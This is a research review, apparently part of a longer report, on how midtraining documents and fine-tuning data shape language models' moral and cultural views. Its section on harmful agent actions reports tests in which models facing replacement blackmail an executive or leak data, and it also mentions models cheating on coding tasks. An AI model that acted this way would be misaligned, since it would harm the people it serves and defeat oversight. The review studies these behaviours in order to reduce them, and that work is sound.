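People from different traditions often agree on a verdict and disagree about the reason. Suppose one community condemns gambling because its religion forbids it, and another condemns it because gamblers lose money that their families need. A developer trains one model on documents that explain the religious reason and another on documents that explain the harm. Both models then get the same fine-tuning, in which every answer tells people not to take their wages to a casino. The two reasons agree about the casino but not about everything else:

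| Question | If gambling is wrong because religion forbids it | If gambling is wrong because it harms families |
|---|---|---|
| May I bet my wages at a casino? | No | No |
| May rich friends play cards for pennies? | No | Yes |
| May I spend the rent on concert tickets? | The ban doesn't cover this | No |

If the documents work as they did with cheese, the two models will give the same answer to the first question and different answers to the others. The two communities would look identical in a survey that covered only whether gambling is acceptable.

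This would produce two models with one reason each, but a pluralistic model needs both. For steerable pluralism, the developer could train one model on both sets of documents, with each argument attributed to its tradition, and then fine-tune it on prompts that name a tradition. For Overton pluralism, the documents could describe an assistant that sets out the main views on contested questions, and explain why an assistant with users of many faiths should do so. The second design is closer to what Li and colleagues tested, because their documents also described the model's own behaviour, but nobody seems to have tried either design.

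Some evidence suggests that explanations are worth collecting. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour. The explanations did more than the subrules to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This is a reason to use sermons, essays and interviews as well as surveys when collecting data on moral traditions.

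### Fewer harmful actions by AI agents

The largest reported effects come from tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model that can use tools takes an unethical action to protect itself or its goals. In a typical test, the model manages a company's email, finds evidence that the company may replace it, and can leak data or blackmail an executive.

Li and colleagues wrote a spec for such situations that drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on ordinary single-question conversations that followed it. The average rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

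The documents helped most when there were few fine-tuning examples. Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many examples to reach a similar score after training on 41 million tokens of documents. Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning. Midtraining may therefore be most useful for the groups that post-training data covers least, because a developer may have thousands of pages about their traditions but few people to write example answers.

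Anthropic used a similar method on its Claude models, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The team generated documents about the company's constitution for Claude, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The documents included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and some criticised the constitution. After training on them and on a small general set of chats, a model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Larger collections worked better, up to the 350 million tokens tested.

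The team also checked whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already been trained on constitutional documents, and trained them on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents encourage, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when it rewards something else.

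The most efficient data in the same work was in chat format. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell from 22% to about 1%. The starting models and tests differ from those in the document experiments, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. Kutasov and colleagues had the impression that combining explanations of principles with demonstrations works best.

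Baines and colleagues discuss a study of "constitutional midtraining" by Cho and colleagues, which has a more useful control. Cho and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution, mixed with ordinary text, and compared it with a model trained on only the ordinary text. They tested both after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on maths problems. The constitutional models blackmailed less at every stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 points respectively.

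Straight after midtraining, the constitutional models also did better than the control when a user applied pressure over two turns and when two values conflicted, but these gains disappeared after fine-tuning. This is worrying because moral disagreements normally involve pressure and conflicting values. A model might describe several views of gambling when first asked, then drop all but one when the user replies, "Come on, you know it's harmless."

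Cho and colleagues also varied the order of the documents and whether the documents included an explicit passage of reasoning. Neither change made a lasting difference. They suspect that their reasoning passages were not distinct enough for a fair test. The result therefore doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, in which the two sets of documents gave different reasons.

### Knowing a view without acting on it

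Midtraining adds knowledge more dependably than it changes behaviour. For example, *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models for which synthetic multiple-choice questions about regional culture made up almost 10% of the data in the last phase of pretraining. Adding cultural data improved the models' scores on tests of local knowledge, including Indonesian and Turkish ones. Those tests are also multiple choice, so practice with the format may have helped. They also don't measure moral views.

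Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by rewriting constitutional documents as chats. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it. The difference was small on open-ended questions, which require the model to apply what it learned. Similarly, the Google DeepMind team's first midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved the documents, midtraining helped on most of its four behavioural tests, while chat fine-tuning helped on all four.

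Claude also answered questions about its values differently depending on whether they referred to it as "Claude" or "you". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character in the documents. The gap is likely to be larger for documents about what Indonesians believe, since those don't describe the model at all.

### What later training can undo

Baines and colleagues used their invented shipping world to test how easily fine-tuning can override midtraining documents. In that world, a charter shares out voyages among crews by rules that ignore cost. They midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 decisions in which the two motives favoured the same crew. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed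 the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposing motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. The other 98% of examples fitted both motives, so the only examples that could distinguish between them favoured the motive opposed to the documents. This makes the result less strange, but it is still striking that 164 examples could outweigh so much text. The first model also continued to endorse the charter in conversation, so testing it only with questions about its values would have missed the change.

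In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, and both sets of documents had a weaker effect. A developer who wants to represent two traditions might well choose a balanced set like this. In the shipping world, the prompts contained nothing to indicate when each motive applied. Naming the tradition in each prompt might avoid the problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

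The documents gave some protection in a more realistic case. The team repeated the agentic misalignment experiment on Qwen2.5 and reversed the advice in 2% of the fine-tuning examples. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. Here, the other 98% of examples supported the documents, which may be why more of their effect survived.

Fine-tuning a model on some of a tradition's rules may not get it to follow the rest. When the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain shrank when the team removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and kept only descriptions. In a second setting, which used an invented version of the Python programming language, fine-tuning on four rules reduced the largest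 model's use of four others from 75% to 50%. By analogy, demonstrations about gambling and divorce could weaken what a model learned about euthanasia from the documents. Including at least a few demonstrations on every topic that matters would be safer.

The effect of midtraining may also depend on the subject of later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. That model scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on chats with similar content. The comparison favored the first model, which trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning.

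Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared the animal-welfare model with a matched control, a model midtrained on documents about urban density. After instruction-tuning, the animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. So the content of the documents can still make a modest difference after later training.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) then asked which kinds of later training do the most damage. They took a model midtrained on animal compassion and fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 coding examples, all in English.

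| Animal-welfare questions | Before fine-tuning | After helpfulness data | After coding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.2% | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| Other languages | 38.6% | 22.9% | 48.6% |

The difference between the two kinds of data also appeared in languages other than English. A separate reinforcement learning experiment showed a difference in the same direction, with scores of 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training, although the two runs used different reward models.

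Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data interferes with compassion because both involve giving advice and making judgements, while coding data doesn't affect that behaviour. If they are right, chat data is more likely to weaken moral views learned in midtraining, and the large share of maths and code in datasets such as Olmo 3's could help preserve them.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the helpfulness data may have made the model worse overall. In a sample of 20 of its answers, two were partly incoherent, and the model's score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%. The study also had no model that skipped midtraining, so it can't show how much of the lost compassion had come from the documents.

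The results on general moral reasoning are less stable. On 67 English questions, the model trained on coding data beat the one trained on helpfulness data by 25.5 points, but across English, Malay and Hindi there was practically no difference. Seawell and colleagues conclude that the benefit to moral reasoning exists in English but doesn't transfer to other languages. But in the multilingual run, the gap on the same 67 English questions was only 2.8 points, well within chance, so the gap may have vanished because the first measurement was unreliable rather than because of the change in language. The judge also gave lower scores to Hindi replies from both models, and on the Hindi questions the model trained on coding data replied in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the other model.

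### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested midtraining in conditions closer to those of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and used Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, in which AI systems face temptations and behave well or badly. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good examples and another on as many tokens of the bad ones, while a third skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

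On multiple-choice questions about the situations in the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, which also weakened in post-training but did not disappear. The differences between the models were even smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.

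Beyond that, it mostly stopped mattering whether the documents gave good or bad examples. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same. On one of the other two, which covered difficult trade-offs affecting people's wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better. Both models matched or beat the model trained without the documents on all seven. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

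OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment a more prominent topic for the models, and that this helped regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. Similarly, documents that condemn gambling and documents that defend it might both make a model more inclined to treat gambling as a moral question. If researchers only compare a model trained on one of these sets with a model trained on neither, they could mistake the effect of the topic for the effect of the view.

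### Why the results differ

The studies vary in almost every respect:

| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons, 41 million tokens | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Demonstrations of the same spec | Harmful actions by agents fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution and stories, up to 350 million tokens | Claude | General chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness in one experiment | Blackmail was 19% instead of 65% after general chats |
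| Cho and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution, 137 or 258 million tokens | Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | General fine-tuning, then maths | Blackmail was about 18 points lower, with no lasting gain under pressure |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for shipping clerks, 190 million tokens | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | Demonstrations, with 2% against the charter | Choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13% |
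| Seawell and colleagues | Animal compassion, 3,000 documents | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Helpfulness or coding examples | Scores on English animal-welfare questions were 35.7% or 65.2% |
| OpenAI | AI systems behaving well or badly, 340 million tokens each | About the size of o4-mini | Long reasoning training without safety data | Effects were clear near the documents but absent on average in agent tests |

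The results partly agree. Li, Kutasov, Cho and their colleagues drew their strongest evidence from blackmail and similar scenarios, and blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's midtrained models did substantially better than the baseline. On that test, good examples helped more than bad ones. OpenAI also tested many other things, where it found less improvement. None of the three positive studies reports a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems, so part of their gains could come from the topic alone.

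The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues got their results with about an eighth as much text as OpenAI used. Model size is also a poor explanation, because the constitutional midtraining study found a lasting effect on blackmail at 120 billion parameters.

The type of document is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's documents described individual decisions by AI systems and the reasons for them, but didn't set out general principles as a spec or constitution does. OpenAI lists documents about a model's spec among the alternatives it would like to see tested. OpenAI also trained on the documents alone, while Baines, Cho and their colleagues mixed theirs with ordinary text. Leaving out ordinary text did no obvious damage, since the midtrained models did as well as the baseline on science and coding tests, but it may have affected how well the lessons carried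 over to new situations.

Later training probably explains more. Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations that supported them, and Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI's long training on maths and code didn't reinforce the documents in either way. The shipping experiments give this explanation some support. In one model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the team fine-tuned on demonstrations that fitted both motives, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same kind of decision without written-out reasoning. However, Cho and colleagues found that the reduction in blackmail survived general fine-tuning and maths training, so supportive later training isn't always necessary. Their later training was much smaller than a commercial developer's.

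OpenAI's models also started out behaving well more often on the multiple-choice questions, which left less room for improvement. They reasoned before answering in every test, so the effects of reinforcement learning had more opportunity to shape their answers.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training one copy of a base model on Li and colleagues' documents and another on OpenAI's, then giving each copy both kinds of post-training. Nobody has published that comparison. For pluralistic moral data, the experiment would also need to test what happens when a user argues with the model's first answer, because constitutional midtraining lost its advantage there.

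## Adding the data in supervised fine-tuning

In the invented shipping world, 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can have this much influence because each example contains the answer itself. A developer who wants a different reply to "Is gambling wrong?" can write that reply, and training makes the model more likely to give it. The hard part is deciding whose reply to write, in what form, and how many such examples to mix with the maths, code and everyday requests in the rest of the SFT set.

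### What to decide before training

A developer can train one model for all cultures or a separate adapter for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). With separate adapters, Indonesian examples can't overwrite what the American adapter learned. But someone has to decide which adapter to use for each user, and the right choice is unclear for an Indonesian living in Texas. An adapter trained on one culture's answers is also a poor fit for Overton pluralism, which requires several views in one response.

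In a shared model, examples from different groups can conflict. Suppose the developer adds 100 Indonesian and 100 American answers to "Is gambling wrong?", and 89 of the Indonesian answers and 29 of the American ones say yes, as in the Pew polls. If the prompts don't name a country, the loss is lowest when the model says yes 59% of the time to everyone, which matches neither country. Naming the country in each prompt lets the model learn both rates, but then the examples don't determine what it says when a user names no country.

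The examples can be survey answers or narratives. A survey example might pair the question "How justifiable is gambling, on a scale from 1 to 10?" with the answer "2". A narrative might be a conversation in which a man asks his sister for money after a bad night at cards. Narratives can include the reasons that survey answers lack, but a language model may have invented those reasons.

The developer also has to choose what share of the SFT set should be moral data. Too little may have no effect, and too much may displace the examples that teach the model to follow instructions. In a set as large as Olmo 3's, a 10% share would be about 250,000 examples.

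### How quickly SFT changes a default

The most detailed evidence on when post-training changes a model's opinions comes from training on ordinary instruction data, which nobody chose for its moral content. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models throughout post-training and asked each copy the same questions. They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, on two popular data sets. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

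The test questions came from PRISM, the collection of conversations with people born in 75 countries. The team rewrote PRISM's opening prompts as questions, grouped them by subject and picked 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty. They used GPT-4o to remove questions that didn't involve values, then drew 50 for each topic. The resulting 550 questions make up V-PRISM.

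Each saved model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The team averaged GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels over the answers and questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

They used two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a phase of training:

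M = p(end) − p(start)

If a model's answers on immigration are neutral with probability 0.30 before SFT and 0.68 afterwards, the drift toward neutral is +0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the training phase that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means the model made nearly all of the change in the first tenth of the training steps.

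SFT changed the models' answers early. On immigration, the smaller Llama model drifted by +0.38 toward neutral answers when it trained on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09, or about 70,000 examples into training. The team saved the first copy of the model near that point, so the change may have come sooner. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, its neutral answers barely changed (+0.01) and its supportive ones rose by 0.15.

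These directions match the fine-tuning data. The team searched each data set for examples that resembled the test questions and judged their stance the same way. About 72% of those from WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Both data sets gave models opinions about immigration, although neither was meant to.

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the WildChat examples labeled neutral and found that 62% were refusals, while 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A model can therefore score as neutral either by declining to talk about abortion or by explaining several positions well, and only the second is Overton pluralism. The scoring also doesn't compare the model's answers with human opinions, so it can show that the model's default stance changed, but not whether it moved closer to what any population thinks.

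### Preference optimisation after SFT

The team then trained the fine-tuned models on preference pairs from two standard data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three algorithms. PPO trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to reward the language model's own responses. DPO trains on the pairs directly, comparing the model with its starting point, and SimPO does the same without that comparison. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on these data sets "induces minimal to no value drift".

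Some of the shifts are larger than that suggests. After training on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca. On all three topics tabulated for UltraFeedback, every algorithm made neutral answers less likely, by 0.05 to 0.24. Preference optimisation seems to have removed some of the neutrality that training on WildChat had added.

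The researchers attribute the small effects to a narrow value gap, which is how far the preferred and rejected responses in a pair differ in the values they express. When they compared the stances of the two responses, they found little difference in most pairs from both standard sets. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and style. If both answers in a pair call gambling a personal choice but one is more polite, a model can learn to be polite from the pair, but it can't learn which stance on gambling to prefer.

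People's stated reasons for their preferences also support this. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) classified the written feedback in PRISM's conversations about values and controversies in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with a response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Value-based reasons also did not become steadily more common as the values in the two responses differed more.

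To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with a large value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. They marked the supportive response as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing response as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat. The last two columns average the results over all 11 topics.

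| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | All topics, support preferred | All topics, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

So DPO can change a default that SFT has set if the gap is large enough. The paper's text describes the 0.46 as a change in *support* for immigration, but its full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 while support fell by 0.06. Bhatia and colleagues also say that DPO shifts a model only partway when the preferred stance was rare after SFT. This fits the immigration result but not the abortion result, where opposition rose by 0.90 and must have become the model's answer nearly every time.

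The ranking of the three algorithms is less certain than it looks in the table. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so larger steps could explain much of its lead. The ranking also changed with the SFT data. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 (0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic), compared with 0.27 for DPO.

One possible reason is that PPO can only reward responses the model produces. A model that stays neutral on almost everything gives PPO few opposing answers to reward, whereas the Alpaca-trained model takes sides more often. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, which is almost certainly a copying error, so these numbers may belong to either model.

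Anyone who wants to reuse the method should also check one setting. Both PPO and DPO have a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, with a weight λ (β in the paper). Bhatia and colleagues write that a *smaller* weight keeps DPO closer to the start, but the standard formula implies the opposite. Let d be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO then predicts the preference with probability

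σ(λd) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

To reach 73%, λd must equal 1. This means d must grow to 10 when λ is 0.1, but only to 2 when λ is 0.5. A smaller λ lets the model move further, so a developer who followed the paper's description would adjust λ in the wrong direction.

These problems affect the comparison between algorithms more than the results on SFT. Ordinary instruction data can set a model's default on contested questions early in fine-tuning, and standard preference data may then change it only modestly because the pairs contain little disagreement about values. The team left a comparison of SFT with pretraining for future work. All four base models had already finished pretraining, so SFT may have been selecting among views they learned there.

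A separate experiment on much larger models supports the claim that SFT matters more than later training. Google DeepMind applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas for AI systems, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe replies to harmful ones, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across the tests, which surprised the researchers.

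They warn that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. They also attribute the models' safety properties to pretraining and SFT together, so the experiment doesn't separate those two stages either. If the SFT data includes responses from earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning, SFT could be passing on what those models learned from it. None of the tests concerned moral disagreement between cultures, and a model that refuses to help with a poisoning can still give everyone an American answer about gambling.

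### Survey answers and stories

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, including Korean, Greek and Arabic. They started with answers from the World Values Survey, then tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd's short stories about social norms. They tested the adapters by having them judge whether 68,607 texts in the relevant languages were offensive. This task is very different from answering survey questions, so it tests whether values learned from a survey carry over to other tasks.

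Fine-tuning on survey answers alone mostly didn't help. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and wrongly flagged texts, rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the base Llama model but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version. The base model's gain may have little to do with culture. Its share of unusable responses fell from 20% to 15%, so it had probably become better at answering in the required format.

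If each adapter had learned its own culture, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean texts and the Greek adapter on the Greek ones. The team measured this with a score called C-DIST. Let Mᵢⱼ be the F1 score of culture i's adapter on culture j's texts. Then

C-DIST = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

The formula divides the score of each culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved on that culture's texts. The maximum is 1, which occurs when every culture's own adapter is the best. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.76 with survey data, so a culture's own adapter reached only about three-quarters of the best score on average.

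| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. The table supports this for NormAd combined with the survey, but also adding Wikipedia left Llama no better than with the survey alone and made the other two models worse. C-DIST is also flawed, because it would be a perfect 1 if all ten adapters behaved identically and so tied for the best score on every culture's texts. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean either that its adapters learned distinct cultures or that they hardly differ. Reporting the full grid of scores avoids this ambiguity.

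Training on narratives alone damaged other abilities. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 45 without an adapter and 20 after training on NormAd alone. Gemma scored only 8 after the same training. The team suspects that the models had become worse at following instructions. This is likely, because guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25. Combining NormAd with the survey answers, which are in question-and-answer format, raised the scores to 50 for Llama and 55 for Gemma.

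A second way to use narratives is to have language models act them out. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play both characters in everyday scenes, such as a mentor and a student discussing a research project. They adapted the scenes to each country, so that a bar in London could become a teahouse in Suzhou. A model also described the intention behind each turn, such as staying humble toward someone of higher status. They then fine-tuned seven smaller models on the conversations and intentions.

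Each model took on the personas of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of five countries and answered 44 questions about social values and norms. The score was the KL divergence between the models' answers and the respondents' actual answers, so a lower score means a closer match. It fell for six of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.601 to 0.511, or about 15%. Mistral 7B improved by less than 1%, and Qwen 2.5 7B got slightly worse, although it had started closest to the survey.

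The models were trained on conversations but tested with a survey, so practice with the survey's format can't explain the gains. However, the test always described a persona, so it doesn't show how the models answer by default. The method also risks teaching stereotypes, because a model wrote the conversations from descriptions of each culture based on two academic schemes that summarise whole countries. If that model made every junior Chinese employee deferential, the smaller models would learn that too.

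### How much moral data to mix in

Most SFT sets contain far more general instructions than moral questions. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) tested the effect of increasing the share of moral data. Zeng and Mai converted three existing collections of moral judgements into 421,662 instruction examples, mixed them in varying proportions with the general data for the open model Tülu 3, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each mixture. The average score on ten general tests was between 70.8 and 71.2 for every mixture, compared with 68.5 for the base model. Adding moral data did no visible harm to general ability, at least in a model this small.

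The test of moral behaviour looks for a gap between a model's stated values and the actions it chooses. In the first task, the model rates how much it agrees with a value, such as self-discipline. In the second, it reads a scenario and chooses between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. There is a gap if, for example, the model rates self-discipline highly in the first task but chooses to gamble the rent money in the second.

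The model trained with no moral data had an F1 score of 0.8485 for consistency between the two tasks. The score peaked at 0.8521 with 10% moral data and was lowest, at 0.8378, with 70%. Zeng and Mai trained each mixture once and call the differences modest. A rise of 0.0036 from one run could easily be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to treat 10% as a target. The clearest result was that the model trained only on moral data couldn't produce answers in the format the first task required. The base model couldn't either.

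A model can also be consistent without being pluralistic. It could get a perfect score by rejecting tradition in every rating and acting against it in every scenario. The data set would do little for pluralism anyway, because its sources are mainly in English and trained classifiers filled in the labels that each source lacked. One classifier, which rated scenarios on a five-point scale for moral foundations such as care, loyalty and authority, matched the human rating 54% of the time.

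A developer could adapt the test to check for pluralism. After fine-tuning the model on Indonesian answers about gambling, the developer could ask it to state the view of an Indonesian who opposes gambling, then to help that same person reply to a poker night invitation. If the model wrote a cheerful acceptance, that would show it had learned the opinion but not how the opinion would affect the person's choices.

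### Helping one group at another's expense

Fine-tuning for one culture can make a model worse for another, and an average score can hide the decline. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models "How important is God in your life?" The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10 as members of 63 groups from the United States, Slovakia and China, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered 100 times per group, and the researchers compared the answers with the World Values Survey.

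They used the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are on the scale. If F(k) is the share of answers at or below k, the distance is

W = (1/9) Σ |F_model(k) − F_people(k)|, summed over k from 1 to 9

The measure is 0 when the two sets of answers match and 1 when all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. If all the people answered 10, total variation distance would give the same score to a model that always answers 9 as to one that always answers 1.

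The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, matched worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter on 1,180 examples of how those groups answered other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. This took 14 minutes on one GPU. On the question about God, the distance fell for all five groups, from an average of 0.342 to 0.284.

The average distance for the 23 Chinese groups rose from 0.173 to about 0.250, and the match worsened for 20 of them. After training, the five worst-matched groups were all Chinese people over 50. The match improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups, which partly offset the increase for the Chinese groups. Across all 58 groups that the training hadn't targeted, the average change was small and not statistically significant.

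The adapter seems to have learned to give higher numbers. For the group of American men mentioned above, Bielik had answered 5 about 90% of the time, whereas 37% of the real men had answered 10. Higher numbers brought its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, but further from those of the Chinese respondents, 52% of whom had answered 1. Every training example described an American, so nothing in the data indicated that the change should apply only to Americans.

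Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the match for other groups gets worse. A simpler precaution is to include examples from the groups the model already represents well.

The same procedure failed with Qwen3-4B, whose worst-matched groups were all Chinese. After training on those groups' answers, the match got worse for four of the five but improved for 15 of the 17 American groups. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier safety training worked against secular answers. Their results for elderly Chinese men show answers moving up the scale, although they describe the adapter as pushing answers down. A general upward shift would explain why the match got worse for the Chinese groups and better for the American ones.

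The method also encourages stereotypes, because the training data contained only each group's most common answer to each question. For example, Qwen was trained on one answer per question for all Chinese men aged 65 or over with little education, however much those men disagreed. One-sided examples may also make a model worse at expressing the opposite view when a user asks for it.

SFT can preserve some of the differences between groups. On PLURAL, it kept more of the distance between countries than DPO did, but it still lost most of it.

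### Regional models and cultural adapters

Some developers have built models for a particular region, and others have fine-tuned a general model for one culture. Comparing the two may not reliably show whether cultural data belongs in pretraining or SFT. Yao and colleagues included both kinds of model in the study that introduced their Re³Culture data set, which they published in October 2026.

More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part, with at least 150 from each country. Participants filled in two value questionnaires, then chose realistic questions that they thought revealed something about their culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer. They did this once for what their community expects and once for what they personally believe.

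The team then had language models simulate members of each community and compared the simulated values with the participants' own. Naming the culture or a person's demographic details in the prompt improved the match for general, regional and culturally fine-tuned models. But all of them still matched the full group of participants clearly less well than random subsets of those participants did.

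The simulations made errors that a national average would hide. They varied less between demographic groups than people did, and they generally matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. A developer who uses such a model to write SFT examples is therefore likely to get the publicly approved view of gambling and miss the views of people who privately enjoy it.

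None of this evidence can isolate the effect of the training stage. A regional model may differ from a general one in its pretraining text, size, SFT examples and preference data, and any of these could explain a difference between them. A cultural adapter may start from another base model and use another kind of data. To compare the stages, researchers would have to add the same Korean material to the pretraining of one model and to the SFT of an otherwise identical one.

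### When the gains stay inside the survey

Re³Culture also gives a reason to be careful with SFT data made from survey answers. Yao and colleagues found that a participant's questionnaire predicted which of two values the same person would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The real link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated the participants' priorities into the questionnaire's ten categories and will have made some mistakes.

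Still, people seem to rank values differently depending on the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice. In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity. A single survey score for each value can't represent both patterns, so a model trained on such scores can't learn when the order should change.

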